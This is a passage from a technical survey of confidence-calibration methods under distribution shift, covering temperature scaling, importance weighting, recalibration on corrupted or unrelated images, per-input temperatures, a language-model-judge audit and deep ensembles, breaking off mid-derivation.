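Moreo proves that, for two classes, estimating accuracy, estimating class frequencies and calibrating are equivalent problems, since a perfect solution to one gives a perfect solution to the others. Suppose a classifier flags 31 of 100 scans as diseased, and a perfect accuracy estimator gives 24 correct answers among the flagged scans and 63 among the unflagged ones. The classifier then missed 6 diseased scans, so 30 are diseased in total. Repeating this calculation for the scans at each confidence level gives the fraction that are diseased, which is the calibrated probability for that level. The proof needs an estimator that is right for every such subset, so a good estimate of overall accuracy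 is not enough.

Moreo also turned the proof into a practical method, which sorts the target predictions into six groups by probability, estimates the accuracy in each, and draws a smooth rising curve through the results. On the reviews, the version that used difference of confidences had one of the three best average ranks, ahead of Park and colleagues' method and TransCal. The other two top-ranked methods were adapted from methods for estimating class frequencies.

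### An audit of language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab's September 2026 audit is a hard test for these corrections because its shifts are large and of no known type. Language models acted as judges, giving the probability that another model's answer to a question was correct. There were 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarising. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They ran 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges.

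The table gives results for the main set of 448 transfers, with eight judges of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. It shows the average change in Brier score relative to the uncorrected judge and the share of transfers in which the correction made the score worse. Negative changes are improvements.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
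| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then expectation-maximisation | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Weighting made no difference on the real domains because they hardly overlapped. The researchers had first checked their code on an artificial shift in which weighting had to matter, and there it reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as exact weights did. On the real domains, the domain classifier, which used the words in each question, typically separated the two domains perfectly. It rated every source question as almost equally unlike the target, so the weights were nearly equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A high effective sample size can therefore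 mean either that the two data sets are nearly identical or that they hardly overlap, and the accuracy of the domain classifier shows which.

On an artificial label shift, expectation-maximisation lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true class frequencies would have lowered it to 0.173. It made the results worse when the shift was between real domains, so those changes of domain were evidently not label shifts.

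The best result came from a single temperature fitted on 16 labelled target questions. It did only slightly better than a temperature fitted on source labels, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.254 to −0.097 against −0.231 to −0.081). The evidence for using target labels is stronger with Platt scaling. For four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average when fitted on source labels, but improved it by 0.118 when fitted on 16 target labels.

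## Recalibrating on artificially shifted or unrelated data

Importance weighting and similar methods need unlabelled data from the new distribution. A hospital that is still choosing a scanner has none, and often nobody knows in advance what the shift will be. A practitioner without this data can alter the calibration set by distorting the held-out images, adding labelled data from other sources, or adding images unrelated to the task. The classifier makes more mistakes on the altered set, so an ordinary correction fitted there lowers its confidence. The new confidences match its accuracy on the target data only if it makes about as many mistakes there, so choosing the set requires guessing the size and kind of the shift.

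### Adding noise to the held-out images

Tomani and colleagues add Gaussian noise at ten strengths. The same amount of noise hurts some networks far more than others, so they choose the strengths by their effect on accuracy:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean held-out images.
2. Mark ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from that value down to chance, which is 10% with ten classes.
3. For each level, search for the noise variance that brings accuracy down to it.
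4. Pool the ten versions of every image, keep the original labels, and fit the correction on the pool.

For an ImageNet network with 74.5% clean accuracy, the accuracy levels are about 8 percentage points apart and average 37%. A temperature fitted on this pool suits a stream of images in which every degree of damage, from none to total, is equally common.

They chose noise because they expect a real shift to be the sum of many random changes to an image, which a Gaussian can approximate. The argument is loose, since noise changes each pixel independently while a rotation or a new background changes many pixels together. So they tested on shifts absent from the calibration set, using the distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images from the earlier comparison of corrections. The table compares the new average ECEs, in percent, with the earlier ones for a clean calibration set. Without any correction,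 the averages were 22.3% and 11.3%.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, fitted on clean images | CIFAR-10, fitted on noisy images | ImageNet, fitted on clean images | ImageNet, fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 15.9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Extended temperature scaling | 15.2 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Order-preserving isotonic regression | 16.1 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary isotonic regression | 17.5 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 4.9 |

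Every average improved, but some networks got worse. For VGG19 on ImageNet, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from 4.5% when the temperature was fitted on clean data to 9.3% when it was fitted on noisy data, compared with 5.7% without correction. The noisy data probably made the fitted temperature too high, because the calibration noise was more severe than the test corruptions. The strongest noise reduced average accuracy to 0.1%, while the strongest ImageNet corruptions reduced it to 22%. The Brier score improved less than ECE. With temperature scaling, it fell from 0.627 to 0.600 on CIFAR-10 and only from 0.651 to 0.649 on ImageNet.

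The way Tomani and colleagues computed ECE may make these results look better than they are. They pooled the test images from all strengths of a distortion and calculated one ECE for the pool, so underconfidence on clean images can cancel overconfidence on distorted ones. Pooled ECE can be much lower than the miscalibration on each kind of image. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* fitted one temperature on a mixture of clean and corrupted ImageNet images. The ECE of a 50-layer ResNet was 1.1% on the whole mixture, but within a single corruption and severity, the gap between average confidence and accuracy averaged 4.7 points.

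If the target data are less shifted than the noisy calibration pool, temperature scaling performs worst. As described earlier, a temperature fitted on noisy images did about as badly on clean images as no correction, while isotonic regression kept its calibration on them. But isotonic regression needs a large calibration set. Tomani and colleagues found that a small one could substantially reduce accuracy, because the ordinary version of the method can change the predicted class.

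Tomani and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussian noise in the calibration set with four realistic corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling then had an ECE of 10.2% on the rotated and sheared images, compared with 5.3% using Gaussian noise and 15.8% using clean images. They conclude that their noise represents shifts in general. Another possible reason for its lower ECE is that they tuned the noise to reduce accuracy to chance, as the strongest test distortions did, and the four corruptions may not have reduced it as far.

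The only natural shift they tested was ObjectNet, photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles and on unusual backgrounds. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, every correction they tried gave a 50-layer ResNet a lower ECE when fitted on noisy images.

### Choosing a corruption level by confidence

Calibrating on a single pool of distorted images fixes the assumed severity in advance. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) instead use unlabelled target data to choose the severity. They apply one corruption to the held-out images at its five standard severities, which gives six calibration sets with the clean images included. The corruption is pixelation according to the main text but contrast according to an appendix caption. They fit one temperature on each set and store all six.

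The first method computes the classifier's average confidence on the target images, finds the calibration set with the closest average, and uses that set's temperature. If the target images average 71% confidence and the six sets average 82%, 78%, 74%, 70%, 63% and 55%, it uses the fourth set's temperature. About 100 unlabelled images were enough, and more elaborate ways of comparing the two distributions of confidence did no better than comparing averages. The second method pools the six sets and fits one temperature to them, so it needs no target images.

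They compared both methods with TransCal, the importance-weighting method described earlier, on four natural or cross-style shifts. The ImageNet rows are for a 50-layer ResNet. The Office-Home row averages 12 pairs of styles, and the VisDA row averages six networks that learned from computer-rendered objects and then met real photographs. ECE is in percent:

| Target data | No correction | Temperature scaling on clean images | Closest set | Pooled sets | TransCal |
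|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet sketches | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 52.2 |
| Office-Home | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| VisDA | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 27.2 |

On ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, the choice of calibration set hardly mattered. On the sketches, using the closest set left about a third less calibration error than ordinary temperature scaling. On corrupted images, both pooling and the closest set beat ordinary temperature scaling at high severities, but only pooling did worse at low ones. When Salvador and colleagues repeated the experiment with other corruptions in the calibration sets, the results barely changed on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the choice of corruption mattered more at high severities.

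Reusing the temperature from the corrupted set with the closest average confidence works if sets with the same average confidence also have the same accuracy, whatever caused the shift. Suppose the target images and a corrupted set both have an average raw confidence of 95%, but accuracy is 70% on the corrupted set and 60% on the target images. The temperature stored for the corrupted set lowers confidence on the target images to 70%, which is still 10 points above their accuracy.

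The method has the same weakness on Office-Home. For four of the 12 pairs, the closest set gave exactly the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, so the method must have chosen the clean set because the networks were as confident on the target images as on the clean ones. For one of these pairs, art to clip art, the ECE stayed at 28.1%. The networks had also trained on unlabelled target images to make the features of the two styles alike, which may have kept their confidence high. New subtypes lower confidence less than corruptions that reduce accuracy equally, so matching on confidence would also pick too mild a corruption for them and leave the classifier overconfident.

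### Several labelled sources

Real data from several sources can replace artificial distortions. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, explain why this should help when nobody has target data. Let $w(x)$ again be the importance weight of an input. Someone without target data can't estimate $w$ and has to give every example the same weight. Under covariate shift, the resulting error in the average loss has an upper bound:

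$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[(1-w)\,\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(w)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell^2]}.$$

The weights have low variance when the calibration data contain many examples of every kind of input in the target data, and using more sources makes this more likely.

In the example of sharp and grainy scans, suppose that 75% of scans at the new hospital are grainy, compared with 1% in a calibration set from one old hospital. The variance of the weights is then about 55. Adding an equal number of scans from a second hospital, where 60% are grainy, reduces the variance to 0.9. The estimated accuracy is 89.6% using calibration data from the first hospital alone and 77.8% using the pooled data, while the true accuracy at the new hospital is 60%. Pooling therefore reduces the error from 30 points to 18,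 which is still large.

Gong and colleagues try three ways of using the extra sources. The simplest fits one temperature on all of them. The second groups the calibration images into eight or nine clusters by their features in the network's second-to-last layer, fits a temperature for each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The third fits a linear regression that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, then uses it to predict a temperature for each new image.

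They tested on Office-Home, training on one style of picture, calibrating on two others and testing on the fourth. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles from photographs to quick line drawings, they trained on two styles, calibrated on three and tested on the last. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over all the ways of assigning the styles:

| Correction | Office-Home | DomainNet |
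|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| One temperature, training styles | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| One temperature, other styles pooled | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Temperature from cluster regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| One temperature, target labels | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Recalibrating on images in other styles removed more than half of the calibration error on DomainNet without any target data. Gong and colleagues also report large gains over importance weighting on Office-Home, but they took the importance-weighting figures from earlier papers, which used differently trained networks. For example, they quote an average ECE of 15.4% for TransCal, while Salvador and colleagues measured 11.3%.

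Labelled data from several sources can also be used for training. When Gong and colleagues both trained and calibrated on three Office-Home styles, accuracy on the fourth rose from 52% to 63%, while ECE was 7.0%, about the same as when the extra styles were used only for calibration. Training on the extra styles looks like the better use of the data if retraining is possible, although calibrating on separate styles gave a lower ECE for art and clip art.

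### Predicting a temperature from features

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* also predicts temperatures by regression, but from individual images instead of a few cluster averages. The procedure first fits an ordinary temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on each calibration domain $k$. It then labels every image in that domain with $\hat{T}_k$ and fits a linear function of the image's features $\Psi(x)$ to these labels:

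$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\Psi(x_{i,k})^\top\theta - \hat{T}_k\bigr)^2, \qquad T(x) = \Psi(x)^\top \hat\theta.$$

Each new image gets its own temperature $T(x)$ without needing a domain label. Images from noisy and clean domains have different features, so they can get different temperatures even when mixed in one stream.

The tests included corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, with each combination of corruption and severity as a domain, and RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. For RxRx1, the calibration data came from four batches and the test data from 14 others. The table gives the average ECE over the unseen domains, in percent:

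| Calibration domains | Test domains | Network | No correction | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, severities 1 and 5 | severities 2 to 4 | ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Clean, severities 1 to 4 | severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Clean, severities 1 to 4 | severity 5 | EfficientNet-b1 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Four batches of cells | 14 new batches | ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |

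In the first row, the test severities lie between those in the calibration set, so the method only has to interpolate. The gain is hard to judge from ECE, because with 100 groups and 10,000 images per domain, a perfectly calibrated network could have an ECE of up to about 3% by chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, which doesn't require groups, fell from 4.0 points with a pooled temperature to 1.7 with predicted temperatures. The cell images are better evidence, since new batches are a natural shift and the error fell by more than half.

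Severity 5 is a harsher shift than any in the calibration set. The predicted temperatures still helped the ResNet there, but both corrections were worse than none for EfficientNet. The researchers suggest that EfficientNet's training, which included adversarially altered images, had already made it more robust to severe corruption. A pooled temperature also did worse than no correction, by 0.3 points for a large vision transformer and 2.0 points for a pretrained ResNet called BiT, though predicted temperatures helped both.

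### A new source unlike the others

The same paper proves an upper bound on the error in a new domain. Apart from sampling error, the bound adds three quantities:

- the average error of the correction on the known domains, weighted to resemble the new one as closely as possible
- half the distance between the new domain's inputs and that weighted mixture
- the error that would remain even with the best single correction for both

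If no mixture of the known domains is close to the new one, the second quantity is large and the bound guarantees almost nothing, however well the correction works on the known domains. Similarly, Gong and colleagues' variance is unbounded when the target data contain inputs that never occur in the calibration data.

Gong and colleagues got their best results when the new domain was close to the calibration domains. In one experiment, they trained on scenes from four maps of the computer game StarCraft II, calibrated on four others and tested on two more. ECE fell from 23.4% to 6.3%, close to the 5.2% achieved with target labels. On DomainNet, errors were lowest for sketches and highest for photographs and line drawings, the most and least realistic domains.

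Photographs were the hardest style for a pooled temperature. In six of the ten DomainNet tests on photographs, it was worse than a temperature from the training styles. In all six, the calibration set included Quickdraw, the collection of quick line drawings. In the other four, the network had trained on Quickdraw, so the calibration set did not include it. The worst case was a network that had trained on infographics and paintings, with sketches, clip art and Quickdraw as calibration data:

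| Correction | ECE on photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| One temperature, training styles | 7.3% |
| One temperature, other styles pooled | 19.8% |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 9.2% |
| Temperature from cluster regression | 24.1% |

The network started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so it probably made far more mistakes on the drawings than on photographs. A temperature that suits the drawings therefore makes it underconfident on photographs. Using the nearest cluster limited this underconfidence because it can pick the least unsuitable of the fitted temperatures. Regression can extrapolate beyond all the fitted temperatures, and here it did so from only nine clusters.

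When Quickdraw was the new style, the shift was harsher than expected from the calibration data. The pooled temperature gave an average ECE of 10.0%, about half the 20.2% from a temperature fitted on the training styles, but a temperature fitted on target labels gave 0.7%.

### Adding pictures from no class

In the last approach, Roschewitz and colleagues follow a 2024 method called energy-based calibration and add images from outside the task's classes to an otherwise clean calibration set. They use photographs of textures, even when the task is to read mammograms, and do not try to imitate the coming shift.

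Temperature scaling needs a target for every image, and a texture has no right class. One option is a uniform target, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The loss for a texture image with logits $z$ is then

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k.$$

This loss falls steadily as $T$ grows, because a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer to uniform. Giving each texture a random label would have the same effect on average. The loss on the task images alone is lowest at the ordinary temperature, and a small change in $T$ from there barely raises it. Adding the textures therefore always raises the best temperature, by an amount that depends on their number and the classifier's confidence on them.

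The two invented classifiers from the earlier table show the size of the effect. Suppose that the calibration set gains one texture for every ten task images, and that the classifier is as confident about textures as about the task images. With two classes, each texture counts as half right, so the accuracy on the enlarged set is 0.95/1.1, or 86.4%, and the temperature formula gives:

| | Overconfident classifier | Underconfident classifier |
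|---|---|---|
| Temperature without textures | 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Temperature with textures | 2.17 | 0.81 |
| Clean data: accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Clean data: confidence without textures | 90% | 90% |
| Clean data: confidence with textures | 86% | 86% |
| Shifted data: accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Shifted data: confidence without textures | 84% | 85% |
| Shifted data: confidence with textures | 80% | 81% |

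For both classifiers, calibration gets about 4 points worse on clean data and about 4 points better on shifted data. The temperature rises less if the classifier is less confident on textures than on in-distribution images. If the overconfident classifier's logit gap on textures were half as large, its temperature would be 1.93 instead of 2.17. With more than two classes, predictions on textures count as correct less than half the time, so the temperature rises more.

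Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best number of textures varied between data sets and had to grow with the calibration set. They settled on about 10% of the calibration set's size, which gave a good balance between calibration on clean and shifted data for most corrections and tasks. With this many textures, exposure improved the calibration of single models under natural shift but often worsened it on in-distribution data.

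The textures contain no information about the new scanner or the new hospital, so recalibrating on them helps only because most shifts leave classifiers overconfident. The higher temperature makes the classifier underconfident if the shift is mild and leaves most of the overconfidence in place if the shift is severe. Some shifts leave a network underconfident, as on Pampari and Ermon's artificial data, and a higher temperature then increases the calibration error.

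## Adjusting confidence input by input

Adding textures to the calibration set raises the temperature for every input, including clean ones that did not need it. No single temperature suits a mix of clean and shifted inputs, so several methods set a separate temperature for each input, making it higher the less the input resembles the training data. These methods need no data from the new distribution, and they differ mainly in how they measure similarity to the training data.

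### Density-aware calibration

Before it computes the logits, a network turns an image into a series of feature vectors, one per layer. Two images can have the same logits but very different features in the earlier layers. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, use these features to estimate how far an input lies from the training images. In each of several layers $l$, they compare the input's normalised feature vector with stored vectors of training images and record $s_l$, the distance to the $k$-th nearest one. They combine these distances into a scaling factor that takes the place of the temperature:

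$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\bigl(z / S(x)\bigr).$$

A large distance means the network had few similar examples to learn from, so $S$ is large and confidence falls. As with an ordinary temperature, the predicted class does not change. $k$ is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, where 1% of the training images are stored.

The weights $w$ minimise the squared error between probabilities and labels on a calibration set with no distorted images. Even a clean set contains some unusual images, and if the classifier is more overconfident on those, the fit gives distance a positive weight. Shifted inputs often lie farther away than anything in the calibration set, so the method extrapolates linearly beyond the data used to fit it. The method constrains the weights to be non-negative, because negative weights would raise confidence on outliers. It then applies an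 ordinary correction, such as temperature scaling, to the rescaled logits.

*Density-Softmax* (2023) uses a related formula, which multiplies the logits by an estimate of how common the input's features are in the training data. As that estimate approaches zero, so do the logits, and the class probabilities become nearly equal.

### Two scans with the same logits

The sharp and grainy scans from the earlier example, which have the same logits (1.39 and 0) and the same confidence of 80%, show what distance can add. Suppose that grainy scans have unusual features in two layers and that the fitted factor is $S = 0.2 + s_1 + 2s_2$ (the weights and distances are invented):

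| | Sharp scan | Grainy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in layer 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Distance in layer 2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Scaling factor $S$ | 0.65 | 2.60 |
| Logits after scaling | 2.13 and 0 | 0.53 and 0 |
| Confidence | 89% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |

At the second hospital, where three quarters of the scans are grainy, average confidence is now about 70% and accuracy is 60%, so overconfidence has halved from 20 points to 10. The same formula works at the first hospital, where average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 80%.

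### Results on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues tested 12 networks on corrupted images. The table gives ECE in percent for six of them, averaged over clean images and all five severities:

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Distances, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
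| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, BiT | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Each network was paired with five corrections, and adding distances lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 pairs. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 5 points with temperature scaling. For the vision transformer, temperature scaling alone made calibration slightly worse, and adding distances only undid that.

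The Brier score improved much less. For the ResNet-152 with temperature scaling, it fell from 0.636 to 0.633. The largest drop for any network was 0.023, so the distances probably added little information about which individual answers were wrong.

The fitted weights were concentrated on a few layers, which never included the logits. Using every layer gave no consistent gain, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They name the choice of layers as a limitation, because the most useful layers depend on the architecture and on the network's size relative to the data.

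### Energy-based calibration

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, need only the logits to set each input's temperature. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The energy retains the overall level that softmax discards:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}.$$

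An input's energy, the negative log of the sum of its exponentiated logits, is −2.41 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and −7.41 for 7, 6 and 5. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input or a wrong answer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, energy rose and accuracy fell as the corruption became more severe.

The method has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the calibration set.
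2. Add images from outside the task's classes, count every prediction on them as wrong, and fit one bell curve to the energies of right predictions and another to those of wrong ones.
3. Choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the squared error of the probabilities when each input has the temperature

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}\bigl(F(x)\bigr) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}\bigl(F(x)\bigr).$$

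$P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ are the heights of the two curves at the input's energy, so an energy typical of wrong answers raises the temperature. When the energy is far outside both curves, both heights approach zero and the temperature returns to $T_0$, so the most extreme inputs could get the ordinary clean temperature.

For ImageNet, Kim and Kwon used 12,500 labelled calibration images and 3,500 textures. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 calibration images and only 100 pictures of house numbers. The table gives ECE in percent for DenseNet-201. The first three rows average over clean and corrupted images, and the last two are natural shifts, for which they did not test the version without unrelated images:

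| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Energy, no unrelated images | Energy, with unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 26.8 | 24.4 | not tested | 15.2 |
| ImageNet sketches | 28.1 | 25.6 | not tested | 17.1 |

On the CIFAR sets, most of the gain over temperature scaling came from the energy. On corrupted ImageNet images, the energy added nothing until Kim and Kwon included the textures. The large gains on ImageNet-R and the sketches could therefore come mostly from the textures. Roschewitz and colleagues concluded the same from their own tests on natural shifts, where density-aware calibration also had mixed effects.

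Combining the two methods did not reliably help. When Kim and Kwon added the layer distances to their method, ECE fell from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 6.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0% to 5.7% on ImageNet.

### Atypical inputs

An input can be unusual without coming from a new distribution, as a photograph of a rare breed of dog is. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input as

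$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y),$$

which is high if the input is improbable under every class. They estimate it by fitting a normal distribution to each class's features in the network's second-to-last layer, with the same covariance for all classes. Atypicality then depends on the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how widely the features spread.

In one study, among predictions with similar confidence, those on more atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. The study also includes a proof of a version of this for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and a weak relation between input and label. The fitted model is overconfident on average, and more so in each successively more atypical group of inputs. One explanation is that a small error in the fitted coefficients causes a larger error in the logit the farther the input lies from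 the centre. The overconfidence also grows when there are fewer training examples.

When they fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, more atypical groups needed higher ones. Their recalibration method replaces the groups with a smooth function:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \phi\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\,\log \hat{p}(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(a) = c_2 a^2 + c_1 a + c_0.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's own probability, $\phi$ acts as one divided by the temperature, and $S_y$ is a per-class offset that can change the predicted class. All the parameters come from minimising the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set.

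On photographs of skin conditions, the method had an ECE of 7.2% for its worst-calibrated skin-tone group, without using skin-tone labels. This was close to the 6.2% that temperature scaling achieved for its best-calibrated group with a separate temperature for each skin tone.

These experiments used random splits of the same data for calibration and testing, so they show that atypicality matters for rare inputs within a familiar distribution. A severe shift could produce atypicality values well outside the range used to fit $\phi$. A quadratic that falls over the calibration range can rise again beyond it, which would raise confidence on the most atypical inputs. It can also drop below zero, which would favour the classes the classifier rated least likely.

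### When distance does not track accuracy

These methods help under shift only if the inputs far from the training data are also the ones on which the classifier is overconfident, and there is good evidence that this is often true. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that most of 504 ImageNet models were more overconfident on inputs in sparse regions, and that temperature scaling did not remove the difference. In sparse regions, accuracy was 31.7 points lower on validation images than on training images, compared with 0.6 points lower in dense regions. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) estimated accuracy without labels on 13 image tasks. Ignoring the confidences of inputs too far from the training data reduced the error of these estimates by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method.

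Data can move far from the training set with little loss of accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four tabular datasets, including credit defaults and hospital readmissions, on which a pretrained network lost less than about 5 points of accuracy. Detectors based on nearest neighbours, distance to class centres and energy all flagged the new data with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Accuracy falls only if the inputs the classifier gets wrong become more common, whereas these detectors also respond to changes among the inputs it gets right.

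On such data, a correction based on distance lowers confidence unnecessarily. Suppose a new scanner changes the tint of sharp scans, so that their distances match those of the grainy scans in the example, but the classifier is still right on 90% of them. The formula gives them a confidence of 63%, 27 points too low. Without the correction, their confidence would have been only 10 points too low.

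Distance also misses hard inputs that look typical. If healthy and diseased scans overlap in feature space, a new scan in the overlap has many close neighbours, so its temperature stays low even though the two labels are almost equally likely. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) criticises density-aware calibration for ignoring the neighbours' labels, since fifty neighbours that all show cancer produce the same distance as 25 with cancer and 25 without. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat typical inputs with low confidence as reliable because their confidence reflects real ambiguity, but the atypicality score doesn't correct a network that is confident in the overlap.

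*On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) analyses why the distance between training and test features fails to predict error. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), a density-based method lost much of its calibration on corrupted scenes from a driving simulator, so density estimates can fail to keep a model calibrated even when the shift degrades the images.

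*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) separates changes of style, such as noise, from changes of meaning, such as a new kind of object. It measures style changes by the length of the feature vector and meaning changes by the vector's angles to the class weights. The method can't distinguish harmless style changes from harmful ones, because it always treats a shorter vector as a sign of greater uncertainty.

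### Testing whether the prediction changes

A more direct check is to alter the input and see whether the prediction changes. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) makes slightly altered copies of an image and replaces the classifier's confidence with the share of copies that get the same class as the original, so nine matches out of ten give a confidence of 90%. Using mild changes such as cropping, flipping and small colour shifts reduced calibration error substantially.

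*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to changes of style, in models that adapt to the test data as they run. The method alters an input's style in several ways and estimates the chance of a correct answer from how consistent the predictions are. An unfamiliar tint need not lower confidence if the prediction stays the same under other tints. Calibration error was 13 percentage points lower on average than with conventional corrections. However, a consistent prediction can still be wrong. A network may mistake an unfamiliar breed of dog for a wolf under every tint.

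Another option is to keep the distance but limit its effect. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) corrects the confidence of a 3D object detector. The method compares the density of each object's features with the densities in the calibration data and adjusts the temperature accordingly, but only within a fixed range. This limits the damage from correcting for a harmless shift, but it also caps the correction when the shift is severe.

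*CF-NODE* (2026), which grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, uses both ideas. It sets each image's temperature by how strongly and stably the output responds to changes in the image, and keeps the temperature between 0.72 and 1.08. The stronger the stable response, the lower the temperature and the higher the confidence. With two classes, these limits let a confidence of 80% move only to between 78% and 87%, so the method could barely reduce overconfidence on the grainy scans, where accuracy is 50%.

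## Averaging models and training for lower confidence

Some methods average several networks or train one network to be less confident, rather than correcting a trained network's outputs with a temperature for each input. Some of these methods lower confidence by a similar amount on all data, which changes calibration on clean data but not how quickly it worsens under shift. Others make confidence fall faster as accuracy falls, so calibration worsens more slowly. This second effect is more useful, because temperature scaling can already correct calibration on clean data.

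### Where the members of an ensemble disagree

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by separately trained networks. Suppose three networks sort scans into classes A and B, always with 95% confidence. If all three choose A, the ensemble gives A a probability of 95%. If two choose A and one chooses B, the average for A is (95 + 95 + 5)/3 = 65%, although each network is 95% confident in its own choice.

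An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal when all members pick the same class. For example, if three networks give class A probabilities of 95%, 80% and 70%, the ensemble's confidence is 82%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence below the members' average only on inputs where the members disagree on the class, and it helps under shift if such inputs become more common as accuracy falls.

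The table shows this calculation for the three networks. Each is right on 95% of clean inputs and 70% of shifted ones, with 95% confidence on both.

| Data and errors | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, independent errors | 90.7% | 99.3% | 8.6 points too low |
| Shifted, independent errors | 76.1% | 78.4% | 2.3 points too low |
| Shifted, half of each network's errors common to all three | 83.9% | 78.0% | 5.9 points too high |
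| Shifted, all errors common | 95.0% | 70.0% | 25.0 points too high |

If the members' errors are independent, the ensemble is underconfident on clean data and nearly calibrated under shift. If the members all make the same errors, the ensemble is no better than one network. Real ensembles fall between these cases because their members usually have the same design and training data. For example, they may all misclassify a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar, wolf-like dog.

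### Ensembles that become underconfident

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula for the loss of confidence with two classes. Let $Y$ be 1 or 0 and let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to $Y = 1$. They measure

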